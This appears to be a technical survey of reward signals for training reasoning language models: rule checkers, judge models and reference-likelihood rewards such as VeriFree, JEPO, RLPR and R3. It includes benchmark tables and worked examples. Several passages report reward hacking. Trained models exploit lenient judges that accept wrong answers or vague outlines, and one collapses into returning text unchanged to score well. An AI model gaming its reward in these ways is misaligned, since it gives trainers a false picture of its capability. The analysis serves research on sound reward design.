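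| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

The average gain is 2.6 points for the first base model and 2.8 for the second. Much of this improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues collected from cases where Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. Without that set, the average gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions. If the test is that size, the 4.8-point gain on it equals four questions.

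An ordinary dataset would probably benefit less from TinyV, because all 5,000 training problems were ones on which the rules had produced false negatives. However, the scores on MATH, AMC and Olympiad may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier graded those tests. Training with TinyV does less to teach a model the wordings that Prime Verifier accepts, so the model may have lost points for correct answers. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, so the improvement there cannot come from learning the wordings that the rules accept.

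A trainer could instead avoid the problem by using only questions whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, which mostly have short numerical answers. The models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the models trained on hard-to-check problems with only a rule-based checker. Leaving out hard-to-check problems therefore seems to hurt performance more than scoring some of them wrongly, although the two sets of problems also differ in other ways.

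### Accurate judges and modest gains

Chen and colleagues report that versions of xVerify classify answers with about 97% accuracy on xVerify's own test set, compared with 65.9% for the rule-based Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as a reward improves on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

The test set explains part of the gap. It includes multiple-choice and classification questions, which a program for comparing formulas is unlikely to handle well, and Math-Verify scored 53.8% and 29.7% on them. On mathematics problems the gap is much smaller, 86.7% against about 96%. Gupta and Joshi note that models trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in the box it looks for, which left fewer correct answers that only a better judge would accept.

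Huang and colleagues ran a more direct comparison by training the same model on DeepScaleR with different judges applied after Math-Verify. In the table, precision and recall are measured on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and the last column is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Judge behind Math-Verify | Precision | Recall | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
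| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not trained as a judge | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Judge from *General-Reasoner* | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 |

The untrained judge recovers many more wrongly rejected answers than TinyV and makes fewer mistakes, yet the models trained with each end up about equally good. Math-Verify already accepts 94% of the correct answers in this dataset, so even a perfect judge could change the reward for only 6% of them. The untrained judge also added 25.7% to the training time, about four times the overhead of TinyV.

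In a run with xVerify in the same position, the model scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 15.3% with Math-Verify alone. This looks better than the 0.8-point result, but the competition has only 30 questions, and the run with the untrained judge also reached 20.4%.

Judge models help more where rules reject more correct answers. On general science questions, where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers, the judge from *General-Reasoner* raised the score on a difficult science test from 41.4% to 45.0%. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong judge likewise made the most difference when the training answers were hard to check. The choice of checker mattered less on DeepScaleR, which has many numerical answers.

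Two benchmarks presented in 2026, both called *VerifyBench*, test how well judges decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. For one of them, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 questions each from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with long responses and correct answers worded in different ways. According to Gupta and Joshi, models trained as judges were more accurate than general language models but still failed to recognize valid variants of the reference.

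Yan and colleagues' own *VerifyBench* (2025) covered numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and text, and included a second set of harder cases. General language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on the harder set, and the best systems lost 8. Newer models will probably do better on both benchmarks, but trainers tend to use small judges to save time, and small judges benefit only indirectly from improvements in the best models.

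Yan and colleagues also found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the trained model worse than before, while those with 92% or more improved it. This fits the results for DeepScaleR. A judge has to be reasonably good to be useful, but further improvements add little. Accuracy is a crude guide, however, because it treats both kinds of error alike. The rule that Su and colleagues used must have rejected a great many correct answers, yet it still raised accuracy in mathematics by 15 points.

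### Trading false negatives for false positives

The main objection to judge models is that they tend to accept wrong answers, and a model in training can learn to exploit this. This happened with a judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, which left the trained model at 55.5% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.7% when it was trained with Math-Verify alone.

Gupta and Joshi use a simple measure of what a checker's errors cost:

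J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

The first rate is a share of all wrong answers, and the second is a share of all correct answers. If the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, J is the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer. A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that accepts wrong and correct answers at the same rate has J = 0 and provides no training signal.

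In one comparison they cite, on 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. A reward model in another study leaned towards rejection instead, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

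The usual response is to apply the rules first and the judge second, as TinyV does. Huang and colleagues argue that this keeps the rules' high precision and adds the judge's recall. On their mathematics data, Math-Verify alone accepted 93% of correct answers, and adding a 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised this to 96%. The judge alone accepted only about 76%, partly because it reasoned excessively about simple cases.

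But running the rules first does little to prevent false positives. The rules reject nearly every wrong answer, and each rejected answer then goes to the judge, which can still accept it. In the same data, precision on the Skywork-OR1 problems fell from 0.99 with Math-Verify alone to 0.95 with the cascade, about the same as with the judge alone. The rules do save computing time and protect correct answers from a judge that is too strict.

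If the rules and the judge make their mistakes independently on the MATH problems, a cascade of the two rejects only 1.7% of correct answers (16.2% of 10.4%), but it still accepts 33.6% of wrong ones. Its J is 0.65, better than the judge alone and worse than the rules alone.

By this measure, a judge is worth adding only if the share of all correct answers it recovers exceeds the share of wrong answers it accepts. Math-Verify rejects about 7% of correct answers in mathematics. Recovering four fifths of these would add 5.6 points to J, so the judge must accept fewer than 5.6% of wrong answers to help. In general science, where Math-Verify rejects 53% of correct answers, the same judge could accept up to 42% of wrong answers. This would explain why judges add little in mathematics and more elsewhere.

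The real limits are probably stricter. J is calculated as if errors were random, but a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that a judge accepts. In experiments with deliberately added errors, false positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

Huang and colleagues recommend adding a judge only where the rules' recall is not already high. They prefer judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, because these proved harder to exploit. In their run with xVerify, a judge of this kind, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o's judgments would have given.

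## From May 2025: rewarding the probability of one reference wording

In May 2025, Zhou and colleagues proposed VeriFree to avoid the computing demands and weaknesses of judge models. Its reward is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning trace. Related methods from the same spring use the logarithm of this probability, an average over tokens or a ranking. All of them score a trace by a single wording of the answer, yet models trained this way on short answers have done about as well as models trained with a judge.

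### Where "equivalent" becomes "identical"

Let x be the question, z the reasoning trace, y the model's answer and y* the reference answer. The probability of an answer after a given trace is π(y|x,z). Zhou and colleagues derive their reward in four steps:

1. Training with a checker maximizes the expected value of 1{y ≡ y*}, which is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise.
2. Assume that only one string is correct. The reward becomes 1{y = y*}, which is 1 only if the two answers are identical.
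3. For a given trace, the expected reward is the sum of π(y|x,z) · 1{y = y*} over all possible answers y.
4. Every term in this sum is zero except the one for the reference, so the expected reward is π(y*|x,z).

The wording problem comes from the assumption in step 2. Without it, the sum in step 3 would include every answer equivalent to the reference, and the reward would be their total probability. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, wrote down this total for a closely related method but judged that computing it would take too much work, because a trainer would have to list every answer that counts as a match.

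Zhou and colleagues state their assumption openly, and in return for it they get a less noisy reward. Suppose a trace gives the reference a probability of 0.10. If the trainer samples an answer and compares strings, the reward is 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.10 every time. Both rewards have the same average, but VeriFree's doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to produce. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of the update never has higher variance than the one based on sampled answers. The proof concerns only noise, and 0.10 is still far too low if the trace leads to a correct answer, however it is worded, 95% of the time.

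The update has two parts. For the i-th of G traces, with reward Rᵢ, it is

Aᵢ · ∇ log π(zᵢ|x) + Rᵢ · ∇ log π(y*|x,zᵢ)

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and Aᵢ is Rᵢ minus the average reward of the other traces. The first part is the usual comparison between traces. The second part trains the model to write the reference answer after the trace. Its weight Rᵢ is never negative, so it always pushes the reference wording up, and equivalent wordings lose probability as a result.

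Even a difference in tokenization can matter. The closing bracket of the tag before the answer can merge into one token with the characters after it, so the same text may split into different tokens once the trainer inserts the reference. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the trace just before that bracket. Training became unstable when they ended it after the bracket instead.

### A sound trace that scores below a weak one

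A model might write two traces for the earlier question of whether quantum physics is deterministic, where the reference answer is "No". The reasoning in trace A is sound and makes the model likely to answer in a full sentence. Trace B is muddled and leaves "Yes" and "No" almost equally likely.

| Answer | Probability after trace A | Probability after trace B |
|---|---|---|
| No (the reference) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
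| Quantum physics is not deterministic. | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| VeriFree's reward | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Trace A leads to a correct answer 95% of the time and trace B 55% of the time, but B gets the higher reward. In a group of just these two, A has an advantage of −0.35 and B of +0.35, so training discourages the sound trace and encourages the muddled one. Rewarding equivalent answers too would give A an advantage of +0.40 and B −0.40.

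The reward is the probability of a correct answer multiplied by the share of that probability that goes to the reference wording. For A it is 0.95 × 0.105, and for B it is 0.55 × 0.82. If the share were the same after every trace, the rewards would be too small but in the right order. The order is wrong here because the share varies from trace to trace.

The second part of the update can correct the order of the scores. If the model learned to state every negative conclusion as a bare "No", A would score 0.95 and B 0.55. But the push towards "No" is weaker after A, where it is needed more, because its weight is 0.10 there and 0.45 after B. Meanwhile, the first part of the update is making traces like A rarer. The correction should work best when the references follow a common style, because a model can learn from other questions that answers in a dataset are short, but not whether a particular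 reference uses "fourfold" or "by a factor of four".

### Logarithms, averages and ranks

Tang and colleagues had proposed JEPO, which uses the logarithm of the reference's probability, in March 2025 to train on answers that are hard to check, such as proofs. They aim to raise log π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the probability of the reference averaged over all the traces the model might write. That is difficult to optimize directly, so they raise the average of log π(y*|x,z) over traces z instead. This average is a lower bound on the target because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. A second version takes the logarithm of the average probability over several traces, which gives a tighter bound, and credits each trace with the difference it makes to that value.

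Taking the logarithm does not change which of two traces scores higher. Trace A gets −2.30 and trace B gets −0.80. In the version with several traces, A's contribution is −0.49 and B's is +1.01. The logarithm does change how the reward behaves when the model rarely uses the reference wording. If only 1% of each trace's correct answers are in that wording, VeriFree's rewards and advantages shrink to a hundredth of their proper size. With logarithms, the same factor shifts every trace's score equally and cancels when the scores are compared. But a drop in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 then counts as much as a drop from 0.5 to 0.05, so an unusual word in the reference can dominate the comparison.

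JEPO also trains the model to write the reference, but with the same weight after every trace. Zhou and colleagues object that this may teach poor reasoning. If a trace concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference is 6, JEPO still trains the model to write 6 after it. Tang and colleagues had a similar concern about memorized answers. On short answers, they got the best results with a weight between 0 and 0.01, which largely removes the problem. On long answers, a weight of about 1 worked better.

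Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, tried to make the reward less sensitive to individual words by using the mean of the answer's token probabilities instead of their product. The product is the probability of the whole answer, and one improbable token can make it very small. In their example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

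Suppose the reference is "The pressure increases fourfold", with each word as one token. After a sound trace, the model may give "rises" a higher probability than "increases". The table uses invented probabilities to compare this trace with one that reaches no answer and one that ends with the wrong answer, that the pressure doubles.

| Trace | The | pressure | increases | fourfold | Product | Mean |
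|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, expects "rises" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.68 |
| Undecided | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.64 |
| Wrong, expects "twofold" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.68 |

The product scores the undecided trace far above the sound one because of a single synonym. The mean ties the sound trace with the wrong one for first place. Both formulas ignore which word is improbable, so an unexpected synonym lowers the reward as much as a wrong number. Methods that weight the tokens, which appeared from June 2025, address this. Averaging also doesn't help in the earlier example, because "No" is a single token and its mean is its probability.

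Yu and colleagues then subtract the reference's score without any reasoning and set negative results to zero. This does not correct for wording either. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.30 without reasoning, trace A's score becomes 0 and trace B's becomes 0.15.

RLPR does differ from VeriFree and JEPO in what it trains the model to write. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare the updates of a dozen such methods in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. VeriFree and JEPO apply the answer part of the update to the reference, while RLPR applies it to the answer the model wrote, which puts less direct pressure on the model to copy the reference's phrasing. The drawback is that RLPR's reward depends only on the trace. If the model follows trace A with "Yes", as it does one time in twenty, that wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one would.

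*NOVER* (2025) ranks the traces by the perplexity of the reference after each one. Perplexity is low when the tokens of the reference are probable. For questions with an objectively correct answer, the trace with the lowest perplexity gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. For open-ended tasks, every trace gets a reward based on its rank.

Ranking prevents extreme values but turns small differences into large ones. Among the three traces about pressure, the undecided one would receive the whole reward. In a group of eight, ignoring the method's smaller rewards for format and brevity, the top-ranked trace gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Even if all eight traces are equally sound, seven are penalized, and which seven may depend on phrasing.

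The perplexity formula also divides by a factor that grows with the length of the trace, so if two traces make the reference equally probable, the longer one scores better. The team added the reward for brevity after some runs produced overlong, garbled reasoning and others produced almost no reasoning. This reward goes to traces that are both shorter and lower in perplexity than others.

### Comparing the rewards with human labels

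Yu and colleagues tested how well their reward separates correct responses from incorrect ones. They sampled eight responses per question from two datasets, one general and one mathematical, and had people mark each response as right or wrong. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

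On the general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and the judge from *General-Reasoner* scored 0.69. Yu and colleagues report that the mean token probability was at least 20% better than the judge, which means at least 0.83, or 0.89 if they mean percentage points. On the mathematical questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.95, the judge scored 0.92, and the mean token probability was at least 2% better than the judge.

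Part of the advantage on general questions comes from using a graded score. A checker that only outputs yes or no gives many responses the same score, and the area counts each tie between a correct and an incorrect response as half a failure. For such a checker, the area equals (1 + J)/2, where J, introduced earlier, is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The rules' area of 0.61 corresponds to a J of 0.22, so if they accepted no wrong answers, they accepted only 22% of the correct ones. The judge's J was 0.38. Its probability of a "yes" might have scored better than its verdicts, but Yu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

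The sample was also not designed to test rewording. Yu and colleagues randomly selected 50 questions from each dataset, using only questions with both correct and incorrect responses. The measure requires both, but this restriction leaves out questions that the model always answers correctly. On those questions, any difference in reward between responses is unwarranted, and phrasing may account for much of it. The measure also never compares two correct responses. A reward could therefore score close to 0.9 and still be consistently higher for correct answers that use the reference wording.

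### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge from *General-Reasoner*. The table gives accuracy in percent on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model size | MMLU-Pro, untrained | With judge | VeriFree | SuperGPQA, untrained | With judge | VeriFree |
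|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matches the judge or beats it by up to 1.3 points. This is good evidence that its reward can improve reasoning, but three features of the experiment make the wording problem hard to see.

Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions whose reference answer was shorter than seven tokens. Short answers have fewer wordings, and a model can quickly learn to be brief. Both tests in the table are multiple-choice, so they can't show how often training marked down a correct answer for its phrasing, though they would reveal serious damage to the model's reasoning. The judge-based training also penalized wording, subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each unit of difference in length between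 the model's answer and the reference, up to 0.5. A correct answer much longer than the reference could therefore lose half its reward even though the judge had accepted it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that MMLU-Pro accuracy correlated strongly (0.82) with the average probability of the reference during training. But training raises both, so the correlation does not show that the reward ranks the traces for a single question correctly. In a small test on mathematics problems, adding equivalent answers to the reference improved results slightly.

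The product of the token probabilities seems to be usable as a reward mainly on short answers. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 78,000 non-mathematical questions without limiting answers to seven tokens. With the mean token probability as the reward, the model scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, and 56.5% on Minerva, a mathematics test. With the product, it scored 33.5% and 34.2%, below the untrained model's 41.4% and 37.6%. VeriFree itself, with its short references, reached 47.6% and 49.0% when they ran it.

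RLPR separated right from wrong answers much better than a rule-based checker in the test with human labels, but, as with judge models, this led to only modestly better training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks when trained with RLPR and 52.6% when trained with the rules, while the *General-Reasoner* model averaged 52.0%. RLPR's gain over the rules was 3.8 points for a Llama model and 0.7 for a small Gemma model.

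*NOVER* reports a larger advantage over judges. On general questions from the same source, with a language model grading open answers, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.6%, compared with 30.0% for training with the *General-Reasoner* judge. Training with a general language model as the judge gave 21.6% with strict instructions and 3.8% with lenient ones. The lenient judge had rewarded vague outlines. The *General-Reasoner* judge sometimes received only the first steps of a calculation, finished it itself and then gave the model credit. A reference-likelihood reward avoids these failures because no judge reads the model's answer. But supervised training on the reference answers, without any reasoning, already scored 33.5%, so much of the gap is due to the poor results of training with the judges.

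### Longer answers and a different measure of success

Tang and colleagues developed JEPO for long references, which leave more room for rewording. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 22,000 mathematics problems, at least 40% of which their rule-based checker could not handle. One reference was a whole statement, "∀x ∈ ℝ, x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0".

Training with the checker led to slightly faster progress than JEPO when the checker graded the test. JEPO came out slightly ahead when a language model also re-examined the answers the checker had rejected, and most of its lead came on problems the checker could not handle. A combination of the two did well by both measures, using the checker's reward when at least one response in the group had earned it and JEPO otherwise. This lets the model learn from groups in which the checker rejects every response, including when it does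 so only because of phrasing.

In the same experiment, training with the checker raised accuracy on the test problems but did not raise the probability of the reference answers. Tang and colleagues point out that the checker accepts a set of answers. The total probability of that set can rise while the probability of the stored wording stays the same. A reference-likelihood reward would not reflect such an improvement.

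Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards under the same conditions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on short mathematical answers and on long answers, including proofs. The table shows their results for the Qwen model. A perplexity of 3 means that each token of the reference is about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among three equally likely options.

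| Training | MATH, most likely answer (%) | MATH, sampled answer (%) | Perplexity of proofs | Trace length before proofs (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 for the answer | 55.9 | 55.4 | – | – |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 56.5 | 53.3 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean token probability, as in RLPR | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 2.77 | 5 |
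| Supervised, without reasoning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.77 | 5 |

On short answers, all the rewards work about equally well if the model gives its most likely answer. If it samples an answer according to its probabilities, the log-probability reward does 11 points worse than the reward of 1 or 0. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say this is because the log-probability reward teaches a model to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

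However, the formulas for both the reward of 1 or 0 and the test score count only the reference answer as a success. Some of the sampled "failures" may therefore be equivalent answers in other words, and some of the rise from 21% to about 56% may come from learning how the dataset's answers are written. The comparison shows that the rewards are similarly good at training models to produce the reference answer, but not necessarily at training them to reason.

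The model learned nothing from VeriFree's reward on proofs. At a perplexity of 3.27, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵¹, so every trace gets a reward of practically zero. The log-probability reward avoids this problem, but the model trained with it stopped reasoning. Its traces shrank to five formatting tokens, and it predicted the proofs exactly as well as a model trained without reasoning. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that gains from log-probability rewards may partly reflect shorter traces instead of better reasoning.

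Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, the reference tended to have a lower log-probability after longer traces, so training on that reward would push the model towards shorter ones. They could keep the traces long by penalizing short ones or by holding the model closer to its original state, but the results got worse. They have no complete explanation.

Wording may partly explain the loss of reasoning. Much of a written proof is phrasing that correct reasoning cannot predict, and a trace written in a different style may even make that phrasing harder to predict. The loss may also depend on how long training lasts. Tang and colleagues trained for roughly ten times as long, with larger batches, and JEPO eventually predicted proofs better than supervised training did. They measured this by the probability of the reference proofs, so a correct proof worded differently would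 not have counted there either.

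## From June 2025: weighting the reference tokens that reasoning affects

VeriFree, JEPO and RLPR treat every token of the reference answer alike. In June 2025, *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving more weight to the tokens whose probability depends on the reasoning. (This is a different Xu from the first author of *TinyV*.) These "reasoning-reflective" tokens make up only about 2 to 3% of a long reference, and the rest are about equally likely whatever the model's reasoning. The weights reduce the noise from these other tokens, but they can make the wording problem worse, because a token's probability may depend on the phrasing a trace leads up to as well as on its conclusion.

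### Why an average dilutes the critical tokens

Xu and colleagues noticed the problem in a task where a model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. They sampled 16 responses for one paragraph, ranked them by hand, and scored each reasoning trace by summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in an expert's revision. A trace that gave up scored higher than one that correctly worked out that a section of the paper had moved. Most tokens in the expert's revision had similar probabilities after every trace, and only three varied clearly.

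The effect, which the paper calls dilution, gets worse as the reference gets longer. Suppose a reference has t tokens, one of them critical, and a good trace raises the probability of that token by 0.5. The mean over all tokens then rises by only 0.5/t. The probabilities of the other tokens also vary slightly from trace to trace, say by 0.06. If they vary independently, the changes partly cancel and move the mean by about 0.06/√t. The ratio of the useful difference to this noise therefore falls in proportion to 1/√t, from 1.7 for 25 tokens to 0.4 for 400.

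If the other tokens' probabilities rise and fall together, for instance because some traces shift the model toward a more formal style, their changes don't cancel out. The noise stays at 0.06, and the ratio falls in proportion to 1/t, to 0.33 for 25 tokens and 0.02 for 400.

Both results assume that the number of critical tokens stays the same as the reference gets longer. If instead 2 or 3% of the tokens are critical at any length, the ratio doesn't fall, and the only difficulty is that the share is so small.

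A second problem is that the earlier tokens of the reference help the model predict the later ones. If the answer is "Lionel Messi" and the trace names the wrong footballer, "Lionel" is improbable. But once the trainer supplies "Lionel", "Messi" becomes very likely, so the bad trace gets credit for it. The first version of Xu and colleagues' method subtracted the log-probability that each token has after a masked trace, which contains no reasoning. If the whole rollout group shares the same masked trace, this subtraction shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

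### How R3 sets the weights

The reward is called R3, short for Reasoning Reflection Reward. In the revised version of May 2026, the trainer computes it in four steps:

1. Append the reference to each trace in the rollout group and record p(i,j), the probability of reference token j after trace i.
2. For each token, compute σ(j), the standard deviation of its probability across the traces.
3. Give each token the weight w(j) = exp(ω·σ(j)) / Σ exp(ω·σ(k)), where the sum runs over all tokens k of the reference. This is a softmax, so the weights add up to 1. The sharpness ω is between 1 and 2, depending on the dataset.
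4. Clip very low and very high probabilities, and add up w(j) · p(i,j) over the tokens to get the reward of trace i.

The lower clipping limit is about 0.05 or less, and the upper limit is about 0.85 or more. A rise in a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.97 therefore adds no reward, which makes sense because the model would almost certainly write it anyway.

The table shows an invented example with ten reference tokens, two traces and a sharpness of 2. Trace A is good and trace B is bad. All the probabilities lie within the clipping limits.

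| | After trace A | After trace B | σ | Weight in a plain mean | Weight in R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine style tokens | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| The critical token | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| Reward as a plain mean | 0.530 | 0.534 | | | |
| Reward with R3 | 0.544 | 0.522 | | | |

The plain mean scores the bad trace higher, because nine small differences add up to more than one large one. R3 raises the weight of the critical token by about half, which is enough to rank the good trace first.

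The correction is mild, however. The standard deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5, so at a sharpness of 2 a token can have at most 2.7 times the weight of one that doesn't vary. With the numbers in the table, a plain mean ranks the traces correctly with up to 8 style tokens, and R3 with up to 12. In a reference of 100 tokens, both would rank the bad trace higher. This is a hard case because all the style tokens favor the same trace. In practice some of their differences would cancel, so R3 would work on longer references.

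### Results on four datasets

In the revised version, Xu and colleagues used four datasets. The references average 258 tokens in ParaRev (the paragraph revisions), 116 in RaR-Medicine (medical questions), 1,204 in ContractNLI (questions about legal contracts) and 6 in FinQA (calculations from financial reports). The team trained Qwen3-14B on the first three and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on FinQA, with 16 responses per question.

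For ParaRev and RaR-Medicine, the score is a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model picks the trained model's answer over the untrained model's. A win rate of 50 means no improvement. ContractNLI uses macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, and FinQA uses accuracy.

| Training reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
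|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Mean token probability with clipping | 55.1 | 53.4 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| R3 (clipping and weights) | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with a filter on the questions | 59.8 | 55.7 | – | – |
| Full method, with filter and rubric gates | 63.7 | 57.6 | – | – |

The weights themselves add 2.7 points on ParaRev, 1.4 on ContractNLI, 0.8 on RaR-Medicine and 0.4 on FinQA. They help least on the shortest references, as expected if they work by reducing dilution. But they account for less than a third of the full method's lead over the mean token probability on ParaRev, and about a sixth on RaR-Medicine.

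Training with R3 also takes fewer steps. On ParaRev, it matched the best result from training with the mean token probability in 96 steps instead of 288. It took 128 steps instead of 256 on RaR-Medicine, 208 instead of 320 on ContractNLI, and 320 instead of 384 on FinQA.

Access to the references does not explain these gains. Supervised training on the same references made the model worse on ParaRev, with a win rate of 43.1, and left it about the same on RaR-Medicine, at 49.7. Training Qwen3-14B to imitate a much larger Qwen model gave win rates of 53.6 and 53.1.

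### Collapse, filters and rubric gates

Without the filter and the gates, performance eventually collapsed with both rewards, and slightly earlier with R3. Xu and colleagues explain that when all the traces in a group earn nearly the same reward, R3's weights can magnify the small differences that remain. Their filter therefore drops questions on which even the most variable tenth of the reference tokens vary little. It keeps only 18% of the questions in ParaRev and 16% in RaR-Medicine. A filter like the one in RLPR, which averages the variation over all tokens, helped less.

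On ParaRev, the model could also collapse by learning to return the paragraph unchanged. An expert's revision usually repeats much of the original text, so a plan to change nothing makes most of the reference probable. When the model found no useful edits, this plan received a high reward, and the model soon produced no other kind.

Rubric gates prevent this. A language model checks the responses against a list of requirements written for the question, and the trainer discards the whole group if every response fails. When Xu and colleagues tried adding the rubric scores to the reward instead, the win rates were 54.6 on ParaRev and 52.1 on RaR-Medicine, lower than with R3 alone, and the model still collapsed into returning paragraphs unchanged.

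The gates evaluate what the model wrote, so in principle they can accept a correct answer in any wording. But they only determine whether a group counts. Within an accepted group, R3 still ranks the traces by the probability of the single reference.

### Weighting by difficulty instead of variation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, instead give more weight to reference tokens that a baseline copy of the model assigns low probability when it predicts the reference without reasoning. If b is a token's probability in this baseline, the weight is proportional to either 1/b or −log b. As in RLPR, the trainer then subtracts the score without reasoning and sets negative results to zero.

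R3 gives a hard-to-predict token little extra weight if no trace makes it more or less likely. The weights of Wang and colleagues depend only on how hard the token is to predict, so they can be large for an unusual word unrelated to the reasoning. This matters most for the 1/b version, which divides each token's new probability by its baseline probability b and adds up the results. If reasoning raises a key number from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward rises by 2. If the trace's style raises a rare synonym from 0.01 to 0.04, the reward rises by 3. With −log b, the same changes add 0.72 and 0.14, which is much more sensible because the key number adds more than the synonym.

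Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 general instructions, with references averaging over 400 tokens. For comparison, they also implemented the rewards of JEPO, VeriFree and RLPR, as well as one based on the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table gives their averages over nine benchmarks. (For the two Llama models, these are about two points higher than the plain mean of the nine listed scores, but the order of the methods is the same.)

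| Training | Llama, 3 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without reasoning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Log-probability, as in JEPO | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| Mean token probability, as in RLPR | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Weights of 1/b | 38.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Weights of −log b | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

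The −log b version beats RLPR by 2.6 to 5.4 points, but the geometric mean, which weights every token equally, does nearly as well, or slightly better on Mistral. For a reference of T tokens, the geometric mean is the T-th root of VeriFree's reward, so both rank the traces for a question in the same order. It still scores 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than VeriFree. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the size of the rewards and the way they train the model to write the reference, rather than from ranking the traces better. VeriFree's reward is practically zero on references this long, the same difficulty Kwiatkowski and colleagues found with proofs.

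Training with the mean token probability also made the model's reasoning short and repetitive. Wang and colleagues suggest that easy tokens dominate the mean, so an almost empty trace can score well. With their own rewards, the traces stayed long and varied. Xu and colleagues had seen a similar difference in 2025. Their traces shrank to under 100 tokens with summed log-probabilities but grew from about 1,000 to over 2,500 with R3. Weighting the tokens therefore seems to help keep a model reasoning, whether or not it reduces the penalty for different wording.

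### When the critical token is a matter of wording

The case for R3 assumes that a reference token's probability varies across traces because the traces reach different conclusions. The probability can also vary because the traces lead to different phrasings of the same conclusion.

The simplest case is the earlier question about quantum physics, where the reference "No" had a probability of 0.10 after the sound trace and 0.45 after the muddled one. If "No" is the only reference token, its weight is 1 however much its probability varies. R3 is then the same as VeriFree's reward, and the muddled trace still scores higher.

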